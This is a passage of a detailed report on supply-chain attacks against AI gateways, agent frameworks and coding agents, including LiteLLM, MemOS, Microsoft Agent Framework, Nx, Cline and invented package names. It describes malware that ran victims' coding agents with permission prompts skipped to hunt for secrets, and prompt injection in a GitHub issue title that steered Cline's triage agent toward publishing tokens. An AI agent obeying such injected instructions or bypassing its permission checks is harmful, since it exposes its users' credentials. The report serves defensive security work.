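The same token could undo review, release approval and the pipeline's instructions, because all three were settings or files on GitHub that an organization owner could change. The controls were therefore less independent than LiteLLM suggested in its first status post, which said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

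### What the signature showed

LiteLLM signs its Docker images with Cosign, a tool that attaches a cryptographic signature to a container image. Anyone with the company's public key can check that the holder of the matching private key signed the image and that nobody has altered it since. Both were true of the malicious release, so even a customer who checked the signature carefully would have found it valid and installed the malware.

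The signature could not show which source code had gone into the build, or whether the engineers whose accounts approved the release knew about it. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, an analysis for the security company SafeDep, compared the published source package with LiteLLM's public code, file by file. The build settings had one extra line, which made the build tool add a folder containing the malware to the finished package. The attackers had left that folder out of the published source package, so the extra line was the only visible sign of the malware there. No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contained either the line or the folder.

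A routine comparison of this kind might have caught the release, but it would have needed some care. The version tag on GitHub pointed to a commit made at 06:59 UTC whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0, while the package matched a commit from 08:50. Singh also found four other edited files, but those edits were harmless and also appeared in LiteLLM's genuine releases. A tool that flagged every difference between the repository and the package would have flagged genuine releases too, and people would probably have learned to ignore it.

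The release also looked more convincing than those in March. Version 1.107.0 had a matching tag on GitHub, which the March versions lacked, and the code under that tag was clean. Two clean release candidates had already come out, so users had reason to expect the final version.

If LiteLLM had been signing its packages in March, a policy of installing only packages signed by its pipeline would have blocked the malicious versions, which never passed through the pipeline. The same policy would have let in the October malware, because the pipeline signed it. A record of the repository from which the pipeline fetched its code would have been more useful, although someone would still have had to notice the hyphen in that record.

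### What the release stole

Like the second March version, 1.107.0 used a .pth file to run whenever Python started. It took much the same kinds of credentials as the March versions, plus passwords saved in browsers and the tokens and settings of coding tools such as Claude, Codex and Cursor. Park, drawing on an analysis by the security company Upwind, adds that it read the environment variables of every process it had permission to inspect. When it obtained a machine role's temporary credentials on Amazon's cloud, it checked that they worked.

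The malware also targeted LiteLLM's own store of keys. A gateway often keeps its provider keys in a database and reads the database's address and password from an environment variable. If the malware found that variable, it copied the tables where LiteLLM stores provider credentials and model settings. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, a German trade report, describes the keys on a gateway as the most valuable in a company's AI systems. That is probably right for an attacker who wants access to models, though a cloud role on the same machine may give wider access.

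The release also installed a backdoor through another file that Python loads at startup. On Linux and macOS, the backdoor ran in the background. Every hour it looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, reran the stealer, and downloaded and ran whatever code the server supplied.

This complicated cleanup because pip, Python's usual installer, is itself a Python program, so using it to install a safe version would have run the malware again. Park relays the advice to delete the malicious files before reinstalling, and to replace every secret the machine could reach. Because the theft repeated hourly, a new key placed on a machine that was still infected could be stolen too.

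### How long it was available

Upwind researcher Lidor Machluf reported the attack at 12:06 UTC, 26 minutes after the package appeared on PyPI. It was just after 5 a.m. in California, and LiteLLM did not learn of the problem until shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23.

The Docker images stayed up longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker account. The company removed the malicious images from GitHub's container registry at 13:51, after a little over two hours, and from Docker Hub at 14:20, after 2 hours and 33 minutes.

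| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| How the files reached PyPI | Direct upload with a stolen token | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Matching tag on GitHub | None | Yes, with clean code |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious under four tags |
| Time until the first report | 1 h 19 min | 26 min |
| Time from report to quarantine on PyPI | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 17 min |
| Total time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 43 min |
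| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |

All of the improvement came from faster detection. Once somebody had raised the alarm, the quarantine took slightly longer than in March.

The official Docker image had protected the customers who ran it in March, but in October the image itself was malicious. It carried the new version's tag and the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", which LiteLLM moves to new releases. Users who had chosen "main-stable" for safety got the malware if they started a gateway in those two and a half hours. Users who had specified an older version did not get it, and neither did enterprise customers, who download from a private registry.

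Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, took the download figure from public statistics on PyPI packages. The figure excludes the Docker images and, like the March figure, does not count infected machines. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but these numbers are not enough to support that claim.

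The October rate was roughly 480 downloads a minute, compared with about 780 in March. More users may have started pinning LiteLLM after the first attack, but the lower rate is weak evidence of this because the two figures come from different counters and the March figure covers two malicious versions.

Wiz also saw that, about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. PyPI had blocked the package nearly three hours earlier. Wiz recognized the pattern as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's cloud accounts at the owners' expense. This fits the attacker's behaviour inside LiteLLM, where they also searched mostly for access to models.

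Martin reported on 26 October that no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach and that the attacker was still unidentified. Like TeamPCP's malware, the October malware used a .pth file and a lookalike web domain. These similarities are weak evidence of who wrote it, because analysts had publicly described both techniques months earlier.

### Why the hardening after March did not prevent it

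Besides the isolated environments and signed images, Park lists three measures LiteLLM had added after the first attack: the separate release repository, Trusted Publishing on PyPI, and fixed version tags on Docker Hub. Under Trusted Publishing, PyPI accepts uploads from one named workflow and gives it a token that expires within minutes.

These measures were sensible responses to the March attack, and they may have forced the October attackers to do more work. But they all protected the path from LiteLLM's repositories to its users, and the October attackers got in as the repositories' owner.

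Jensen and Wang emphasize the master key most, calling the incident a strong illustration of what can happen when a company doesn't replace a key it may have exposed. The owner's token seems at least as important. The attackers already held two maintainers' tokens when they tried and failed to change the release repository in the ordinary way. Without the owner's token, they would have had to find another way around the review.

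Even with narrower permissions, the agents' leaked token could have let an attacker steal the pipeline's secrets if it could still push branches containing new workflows. GitHub has a separate permission for editing workflows, which LiteLLM could have withheld, and agents that fix bugs would rarely need it.

### What LiteLLM has changed

During the attack, LiteLLM locked its public registries. Once it suspected that its GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every member from the organization except one account it was sure of, which it temporarily made the owner. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had touched.

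The company replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. LiteLLM later published the new key's fingerprint, a short code that users can compare to check that they have the right key. In mid-November it moved to keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. A keyless signature uses a short-lived certificate tied to the identity of the workflow that requests it, so there is no stored key to steal. Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October release, because the attackers ran LiteLLM's genuine release workflow, which could have obtained a valid certificate.

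On 30 October the company published a longer list of commitments, titled *What we are changing after October 21*. Three days later LiteLLM announced changes to how often it releases new versions and a trial of a long-term-support version, which would receive fixes for longer. Pressure for frequent releases had led to the relaxed approval rule, so the release schedule also affects security.

Other changes deal with vulnerabilities in the gateway itself. On 27 October LiteLLM (2026) announced a wider private registry, which opened on 12 November and distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before the company makes them public. The company reasons that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before most users have upgraded. It still releases every fix publicly, but users of the public version now wait longer for the most urgent ones.

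The security firm Trail of Bits has also reviewed LiteLLM's code, under a programme for open-source projects that it runs with OpenAI. On 23 November LiteLLM said it would release the resulting fixes over the next three to four weeks, with fixes for the most severe issues going to the private registry first.

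## MemOS and Microsoft Agent Framework: credential theft from inside agent frameworks

An AI gateway usually runs as a separate server, but an agent's framework and plugins run in the same program as the agent and can read its credentials and often the conversation. In September and November 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two such components, the agent memory system MemOS and Microsoft Agent Framework.

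### MemOS: malware that ran when an agent recalled a memory

Language models don't retain information between conversations, so many agents rely on separate software that stores notes and looks up the relevant ones later. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), an analysis for the security company Socket, describes MemOS, made by the company MemTensor, as an open-source framework of this kind.

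Malicious versions of two MemOS packages appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September, according to the Taiwanese news report *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). One is an npm plugin that connects MemOS to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. The other is MemoryOS, a Python library on PyPI.

The plugin normally looks up memories before the agent processes a prompt and saves new ones afterward. The attackers added a hidden program that analysts call sckit. StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), found that the plugin launched sckit when OpenClaw's main process started and again at each memory recall. The plugin passed sckit the environment variables of its host process and, during a recall, the text of the user's current prompt. The Python library launched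 sckit on import.

This timing got around a common precaution. Attackers often hide malware in the scripts that an npm package can run during installation, so careful developers disable them. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, a Russian security news report, points out that this would not have blocked sckit, which did nothing during installation. Testing the plugin by installing it on an isolated machine, without starting an agent, would also have revealed nothing suspicious.

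Three of the plugin's releases were malicious (0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25), while the two between them were clean. 林 suggests that the attackers were testing their code, but the clean versions could also have been genuine releases. An ordinary install command fetched the newest version, so two people who installed the plugin on the same morning could have received different versions, one malicious and one clean.

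### What sckit collected

The program searched the user's home folder and the environment of running processes for up to 13 categories of credential. These included:

- publishing tokens for npm and PyPI
- access tokens for the code-hosting services GitHub and GitLab
- keys for Amazon's cloud, SSH keys, and tokens for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets
- tokens for the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, and keys for Slack, the payment company Stripe and the email service SendGrid

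According to Socket's analysis, it also looked for session cookies and for the connection strings that programs use to log in to databases.

The prompt text is the most unusual item, and it is less clear what the attackers did with it. StepSecurity established that the plugin passed the prompt to sckit. 林 treats this as a leak of sensitive data, but the published lists of stolen material contain credentials, not conversations. A leak still seems likely if a user pasted a password or key into the chat. The plugin passed the prompt in an environment variable, and sckit searched environment variables for text that looked like a secret, so it could have picked up the password or key.

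### How the attackers could publish, and how sckit could have spread

SafeDep traced the malicious releases to MemTensor's release pipelines on GitHub. The attackers pushed commits that changed the pipelines' workflows so that each one exposed its npm or PyPI publishing token just before a release. Antipov writes that they created and deleted short-lived branches several times for npm, and used unsigned commits outside the main branch for PyPI. LiteLLM's attacker used throwaway branches to steal secrets in much the same way 17 days later, on 10 October.

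The attackers needed write access to MemTensor's repositories to push those commits. 林 reports that they used a maintainer's GitHub account. If so, it is still unclear how they got into that account. Antipov describes the source of their access as unconfirmed.

Analysts call sckit a worm, malware that can spread by itself. It contained commands to raise a package's version number and publish the result to npm or PyPI. On an infected machine that held a publishing token, it could have added itself to the owner's packages and infected people who installed the next release, some of whom would have had publishing tokens too. It could have crossed from one registry to the other through a developer who published to both. It also carried a template for a GitHub workflow that would run it again after every push to an infected repository.

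By 28 September, no one had seen sckit do any of this, and the malicious versions were no longer available from either registry. The security company Aikido found no public repositories to which sckit had copied its workflow or launchers. The two MemTensor packages were still the only confirmed carriers, whereas Shai-Hulud, an earlier worm, had spread through hundreds of npm packages that summer.

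Aikido could not search private repositories, so it may have missed some spread. SafeDep also found that sckit took its tasks from a server run by the attackers and that those tasks were cryptographically signed, presumably so that nobody else could control it. The attackers may therefore have been able to choose when sckit spread, and may have lost their chance when researchers exposed it within hours. This is a guess, but it would explain why sckit apparently did not spread despite having so much code for doing so.

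### Microsoft Agent Framework: two releases in 33 minutes

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source library for building agents and coordinating their work. Developers can install it through a PyPI package called agent-framework, a "meta-package" whose main purpose is to install the framework's other parts. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis written with two colleagues at Wiz, gives the sequence in UTC:

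| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes version 1.26.0 |
| 17 November, 20:35 | Attackers publish version 1.26.1 |
| 17 November, about 21:08 | Attackers publish version 1.26.2 |
| 17 November, about 21:30 | Neither malicious version is available any longer |

Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the removal about ten minutes earlier. By either estimate, PyPI distributed the malware for less than an hour, compared with 1 hour and 43 minutes for LiteLLM's October release.

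Both versions used a .pth file to run whenever Python started, as the LiteLLM malware had. The attackers gave their files and functions names that suggested telemetry, the routine usage data that many Microsoft products send to Microsoft. A developer who noticed an unfamiliar process sending data to the internet might have mistaken it for telemetry.

The second version contained the same stealer with a different trigger and new file names, so a search for the first version's files would miss it. The first version mainly collected from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for running release pipelines, while the second also collected from GitHub's pipelines. The attackers seem to have realized within half an hour that they were missing many of the machines that install Python packages automatically.

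### Signs of a build outside Microsoft's release process

Read lists several ways version 1.26.1 differed from a normal release. Microsoft's GitHub repository had no tag for 1.26.1, and the repository's main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes each version as both a source archive and a wheel (a package ready to install), but 1.26.1 had only a wheel. Microsoft also normally releases a matching version of the framework's core package at the same time, but the malicious version still depended on core version 1.26.0.

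These signs suggest that somebody built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, as the attackers did with LiteLLM in March. But Wiz had not confirmed a cause by 17 November, and The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reported the next day that it was still unclear how the attacker had gained publishing access.

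A stolen publishing token would be the simplest explanation. Attackers used one earlier in 2026 to compromise durabletask, another Microsoft Python package, though Read has not linked the two incidents. The missing source archive and core package fit this explanation, because taking over the whole pipeline would probably have produced a complete set of files, as it did at LiteLLM in October.

### Managed identities: how a cloud machine gets a token

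The malware copied environment variables, including those of up to 300 other processes, and dozens of files where developers keep credentials. It also requested new credentials from Azure through two systems that security advisers recommend because they avoid stored secrets.

A managed identity is Azure's version of a cloud role. When a program on a machine with a managed identity needs access to a service, it sends a request naming that service to a special local address. Azure identifies the machine that sent the request and returns a signed token that typically works for some hours. The program then presents the token to the service.

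But Azure identifies only the machine making a request, not the program. An agent, its framework and a malicious file that runs when Python starts all send their requests from the same machine. Azure can't distinguish a library requesting a token for the agent from malware requesting one for itself, so it answers both the same way.

The agent-framework malware requested tokens for 12 Azure services, including storage, AI services, the container registry and Key Vault, where companies keep secrets. A token is useful only where the identity it represents has permissions. Permission to read a Key Vault matters most, because the attacker can use the secrets stored there to access other systems.

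### OIDC tokens: how a pipeline gets one

Release pipelines have a similar system based on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed statements about identity. With GitHub as the pipeline's host, it works like this:

1. The owner tells a cloud provider or package registry which pipeline to trust. To publish on PyPI, the owner enters the repository's name, the workflow's file name and, optionally, the name of a GitHub environment, a group of settings that can restrict which branches may use it. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) stresses that all of this is public information.
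2. When the pipeline runs, a job asks GitHub for a token. GitHub signs a statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to and which service the token is for.
3. The job sends this token to the provider or registry, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the owner's rule.
4. If they match, the provider or registry issues a short-lived credential.

GitHub recommends this method because recent attackers have concentrated on stealing secrets from pipelines and then publishing malicious packages from their own machines. MemTensor's pipelines stored tokens that could be used this way. Without them, the attackers would have had no long-lived credentials to steal. They might still have published packages, because someone who can rewrite a trusted workflow may be able to run the altered version. An environment restricted to the main branch would have made that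 harder.

A GitHub workflow needs the "id-token: write" permission before its jobs can obtain OIDC tokens, as npm's *trusted publishers* documentation explains. Once a job has this permission, any library running in it can also request a token, which is the same weakness that managed identities have. Version 1.26.2 requested tokens that Azure would exchange for access if the owner had configured Azure to trust that workflow. On Azure DevOps, both versions used two values that a job may have in its environment variables.

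GitHub's OIDC tokens expire within minutes, so an attacker has to exchange one almost immediately. An automated server can do this easily, but someone who reads the stolen data later would struggle to. The managed identity tokens gave the attacker more time.

SafeDep warned that replacing stored secrets does not deal with credentials of either kind. A managed identity has no password to change. The owner has to remove the malware so that it cannot request more tokens, then either wait for the stolen tokens to expire or revoke the identity's permissions. The owner then has the slower job of finding out how the tokens were used while they were valid and replacing any secrets they exposed.

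### At most 50 captured requests

The malware sent everything it stole to an address at webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect test messages, rather than to a server the attackers had set up. A free address there accepts at most 100 requests and expires after seven days. Read and colleagues confirmed that the attackers were using a free address and that it had captured at most 50 requests. The malware had no second destination and did not retry if sending failed, so a company that restricted which sites its machines could contact might have blocked the theft.

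The number is plausible given the package's download rate. At 41,000 downloads a week, agent-framework averages about four a minute, or roughly 180 to 220 in the time the malicious versions were available. If 40–50% of installations fetched the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM in March, about 75 to 110 of those downloads would have been malicious. Traffic may have been above average because the attack fell around midday on a Tuesday on the American west coast, but some downloads come from mirrors and scanners that never run the code. LiteLLM has around 400 times as many downloads, which accounts for much of the difference in scale between the incidents.

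The 50 requests may have come from fewer than 50 victims, because the stealer ran again each time Python launched and one busy machine could have accounted for several requests. A single request could also contain a lot of data, since the second version copied up to 80 files along with the secrets of other processes. One request from a build server shared by a large company could therefore matter more than the other 49 combined.

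Aikido considers pipelines the worst place to have installed the package, since any job that did so during those 45 minutes ran the stealer with all of that job's access. Anyone who installed either version is advised to replace every secret on the machine. That still makes sense even though there were only 50 requests, because the owner of an infected machine can't easily tell whether its data was among them. Other people who examined the malware could probably have seen the requests too, since the address was written into a public package and free addresses at webhook.site generally have no password.

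### Mastra

In June 2026 attackers compromised npm packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building agents in TypeScript. The evidence about who did it is indirect. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026), published in August, reported that Amazon had attributed a surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group, which security companies track under several names, including Sapphire Sleet and BlueNoroff. Mastra's compromise came about two months before that report and was the same general type of attack, so the group is a reasonable suspect. Still, an attribution for a whole wave of attacks is weaker than one based on evidence from the attack itself, such as a shared server or reused code.

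### How much of this was specific to agents

林 calls the MemOS attack the first supply-chain worm aimed at the memory systems of AI agents. The attackers did hide their code in memory software, but the label could mislead readers about what the code did. The analyses describe code that stole credentials, not code that read or changed an agent's memories. A hostile memory plugin could do more harm than this one did, because whatever it returns goes into the model's context. For example, it could invent a memory that tells the agent to send future invoices to a new address, which would be prompt injection from inside the deployment.

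| | MemOS | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|
| What started the malware | An agent starting or recalling a memory; in Python, importing the library | Any Python program starting |
| Specific to agents | The trigger in the plugin; access to the user's prompt | A few search terms and tokens for AI services |
| Ordinary credential theft | Developer, cloud and publishing credentials | Azure and pipeline credentials |
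| Ability to spread | Built in, but nobody observed it | None reported |

The MemOS attackers had to understand how an OpenClaw plugin works to choose their trigger, but the agent-framework stealer would have run just as well in a package unrelated to AI agents. It did search for environment variables with "OPENAI" or "FOUNDRY", the name of Microsoft's AI platform, in their names, and it requested tokens for Azure's AI services. Its search for "AGENT" probably had nothing to do with AI, because Azure DevOps calls the program that runs a pipeline job an agent and uses the word in its variable names.

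The security experts whom 林 cites say agent software attracts attackers because it sits close to many credentials, its developers have thought too little about the risks of their dependencies, and prompts contain sensitive data. These two cases best support the first reason. StepSecurity similarly notes that the MemOS plugin ran inside a process that handles users' input and may inherit valuable credentials.

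An agent that can act without asking a person each time needs credentials that are available whenever it runs. Credential-stealing malware will find those credentials by searching the places where credentials are usually stored, even if it wasn't written to target agents.

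## Nx and Cline: attacks through coding agents

The MemOS and Microsoft malware searched for credentials with its own code. A year earlier, in August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, that looked for coding agents on the victim's machine and told them to do part of the searching. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorized release of Cline, a coding agent, after a different agent that sorted the project's bug reports had exposed the project's publishing credentials.

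### How attackers took Nx's publishing token

Developers install Nx about six million times a week, according to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem for the Nx team. On 21 August 2025 the team added a GitHub workflow that checked pull request titles. The workflow put each title straight into a shell command, so a stranger could write commands in a title and GitHub's machine would run them. It also used the pull_request_target trigger, which gives a workflow the project's own privileges and was involved in the first Trivy theft. The consultancy Xebia noticed a "Generated with Claude Code" label on the workflow and concluded that nobody who handled it had known about the danger.

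Someone pointed out the flaw on X about six hours later. The Nx team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. But older branches still had the flawed workflow, and pull_request_target runs the copy on whichever branch a pull request targets. The team believes the attacker used one of those older branches on 24 August, according to its advisory, which is reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025).

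The title-checking workflow contained no publishing credentials, so the team had underestimated the flaw. But its GitHub token could write to the repository, because Nx still had an old default that GitHub had tightened only for new repositories. The attacker used that token to start the release workflow with altered code, which sent the npm publishing token to an outside address.

Two days later, at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on 26 August, the attackers began uploading malicious versions directly to npm. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30, a team member noticed at 9:58, and npm removed the main packages at 10:44, 4 hours and 12 minutes after the uploads began. Two smaller packages stayed up until the next morning.

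Strumpflohner writes that the team detected the attack because the malicious versions lacked provenance, the signed record of which pipeline built a package. The advisory's timeline suggests that the user's report came first, and that the team then realized from the missing provenance that its pipeline had not published the files. npm installs packages even if they lack provenance, so provenance protected only people who checked for it.

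Some victims had no Nx projects. Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, installed the newest version of Nx whenever it started, just to check the version number. Opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malware.

### Why the attackers used the victims' agents

The malware ran during installation. Its ordinary code copied environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens, then uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The attackers had earlier sent Nx's npm token to webhook.site, a service the agent-framework attackers later used too. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that webhook.site's 100-request limit made it unsuitable for so many victims, and that using GitHub let the attackers avoid running a server that investigators could trace.

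The malware also checked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent in a mode that skips permission requests and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets. The malware's own code then read and uploaded the listed files.

Using the victim's coding agent helped the attackers because it was already installed and logged in, and it could read whatever its user could read. A request in plain language also contains less of the suspicious code that security scanners look for. Wiz thinks the attackers gained flexibility and perhaps a way around detection, but lost reliability. The attackers rewrote the request at least twice while publishing new versions, apparently to get better results. One rewrite described the job as authorized security testing, and agents refused it more often.

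### What the agents found and what leaked

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, and Wiz collected data from the public repositories before GitHub removed them. Their samples differ, but both found that the agents usually failed.

| | GitGuardian | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Victims in the first wave | 1,079 repositories containing secrets | Over 1,700 users |
| Distinct secrets | 2,349 | Over 2,000 |
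| Victims with an AI tool installed | 33% | About 50% |
| Success of the AI search | 95 of 366 systems wrote the list | Data stolen in under a quarter of cases |
| Private repositories later made public | 10,767 | Over 6,700 |

Refusals probably explain only a minority of the failures, though GitGuardian suggests that many of the tools refused and calls this an unintentional but valuable security control. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of requests and Gemini fewer. If a quarter of the tools on GitGuardian's 366 systems refused, that would account for about 90 of the 271 failures. Wiz saw many other causes, such as accounts with no credit left, settings that confined Gemini to one folder, and agents that searched only Nx's own directory and returned about 15 harmless files.

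The agents also contributed little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI searches produced. GitGuardian counted over 1,100 valid secrets in its sample, so the malware's ordinary code probably collected at least nine in ten of them. An owner who blocked the agent would still have lost the most important tokens.

On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid, about ten times as many as in the first wave. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the first wave's repositories. The share fell to about 5% by the evening of 30 August, after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Most of the organizations Wiz contacted had not known they were affected.

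### The tampered Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, a month before the Nx attack, an attacker tampered with the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding agent. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the attack to a GitHub token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's automated release process included that code in version 1.84.0. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code was designed to call the Amazon Q command-line agent. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes commands meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS concluded that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that customers' systems were unchanged. Its first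 bulletin, on 23 July, described only an attempted change that affected no users, but by 25 July AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the code.

### How Cline's issue sorter led to its publishing tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude investigated and responded to each new GitHub issue, so that people who reported problems would get faster replies. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that the agent could run shell commands, so a stranger could use prompt injection in an issue's title to run commands on the agent's machine.

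The agent's credentials appeared to give it little access. Its GitHub token let it read the code and edit issues but not change the code, and its only other secret was an Anthropic API key. The publishing tokens belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version of Cline every night.

The two workflows shared a cache of downloaded files, which GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster. Anyone who controlled the sorting agent could replace cached files with altered ones, which the nightly workflow would then load and run with access to its tokens for npm and two extension stores. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered this path, notes in *Clinejection* (2026) that the tokens could publish ordinary releases as well as nightly ones. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used a single npm package for both kinds of release.

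The first section's procedure for calculating reach would have missed this path, because it follows credentials and the cache didn't require one. An owner also has to list every place where a low-privilege process can leave files that a more privileged process will run.

### The unauthorized Cline release

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody used Cline's npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool. Cline compared the files with the previous release and found that, besides the version number, the only change was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the MemOS attackers later targeted. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 that morning.

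Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations the same day. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service.

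The harm was small mainly because whoever published the release chose to add something harmless. The same script could have installed a credential stealer. Cline's editor extension, which the company says has been installed more than five million times, was also at risk until Cline replaced its tokens for the extension stores on 9 February.

### What Khan and Cline say about the warning

Khan and Cline agree on the main dates. Khan reported the flaw privately through GitHub on 1 January, and Cline did not deal with it until Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. Khan also lists two emails to the company, one to a developer and a message to the chief executive. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

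Cline and Khan include different details in their accounts of the revocation. Cline explains that it deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February, then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. Khan adds that an anonymous person wrote on 10 February claiming to have npm and extension-store credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every token. Cline's post-mortem doesn't mention this warning. In its correction to Khan on 17 February, Cline admitted that it should have investigated more carefully.

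The attacker probably found the technique in tests that Khan had run in a public copy of Cline's repository, not in Khan's article. Bargury, in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), recovered a deleted issue that the attacker had opened in Cline's repository on 28 January, 12 days before the article appeared. The issue's wording closely matched Khan's tests, and Khan confirmed that the copy had been public. By 28 January, Cline had had the private report for 27 days.

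Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had tested another company's repository and the release was harmless. That is plausible, but no published evidence directly links the account that opened the issue in January to the person who used the token in February. The Hacker News reported that it was unclear who had published the release or why.

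### Two roles for the agent

Both attacks began with a title that a stranger wrote on GitHub. At Nx, a shell ran a pull request's title as a command, and at Cline, a language model followed instructions in an issue's title.

In the Nx attack, the malicious package was already running on the victim's machine when it compromised the coding agent, which the attackers used to search that machine. In Cline, by contrast, the package could be compromised through the agent, because an outsider who could steer the agent could reach the tokens used to publish Cline.

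Restricting the coding agents on Nx victims' machines would have protected few secrets, since ordinary malware took most of them, but restricting Cline's issue-sorting agent would probably have stopped that attack at its first step. Khan recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands and write files, which it hardly needed for sorting issues, and Cline removed the agent entirely.

The flaw in Nx's workflow also has a well-known fix, which is to pass the title to the shell as data so that the shell never interprets it as a command. There is no equally reliable way to make a language model treat a title only as data. Cline now compares giving a shell to an agent that reads such titles to giving one to every GitHub user, which is a sensible basis for deciding what the agent may do.

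Both projects have since stopped using permanent npm tokens and publish through short-lived ones tied to their release pipelines.

### Package names that models invent

An attacker can also publish a package and wait for a coding agent to choose it. One version of this attack, called slopsquatting, uses package names that language models make up. Installing a nonexistent package normally fails, but anyone can register its name on PyPI or npm. The next person or agent who follows a model's recommendation to install it will then get whatever was published under that name.

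In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) measured how often models invent package names. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered about 40,000 programming questions, and Churilov checked the packages they named against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and two or three of every 100 answers contained at least one invented package. Spracklen and colleagues had found in 2024 that commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of packages and open models 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the new test, invented 4.8%, within the range of the four commercial models.

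The models often invent the same names. Of the 2,282 invented names, 104 came from all five models, and these account for about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering a few names. But the registries block some of these names, and four of the 104 belong to a section of npm that outsiders can't use.

Few people seem to have tried this so far. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, and one of the 25 had carried malware. Most of the other 24 are published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect, and some may belong to researchers protecting the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

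These rates come from models answering a single question without access to a registry. An agent that looks up a package before installing it would find that an invented one does not exist, but that check would not help once an attacker had registered the name.

Invented package names can also spread through skills. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido found that 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions to run react-codeshift, an npm package that had never existed. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), Eriksen traced the name to a batch of 47 AI-written skills published in October 2025, which others had copied. Eriksen registered the name as an empty package in January 2026 and saw one to four downloads a day after the usual first-day burst from automated scanners. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skills. Download counts can't prove that,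 but there was little other reason to download an empty package.

Coding assistants make a similar mistake with whole repositories. Users often ask an assistant to clone a GitHub project by name alone, so the assistant has to supply the owner's name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories, and that the invented names also appeared in commands run by commercial coding assistants. The rate is probably so high because the repositories were recent and their owners' names often have nothing to do with the project. It is not directly comparable with Churilov's rate, which covers all the packages that models mentioned, including very familiar ones.

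### PromptMink: packages written to be chosen

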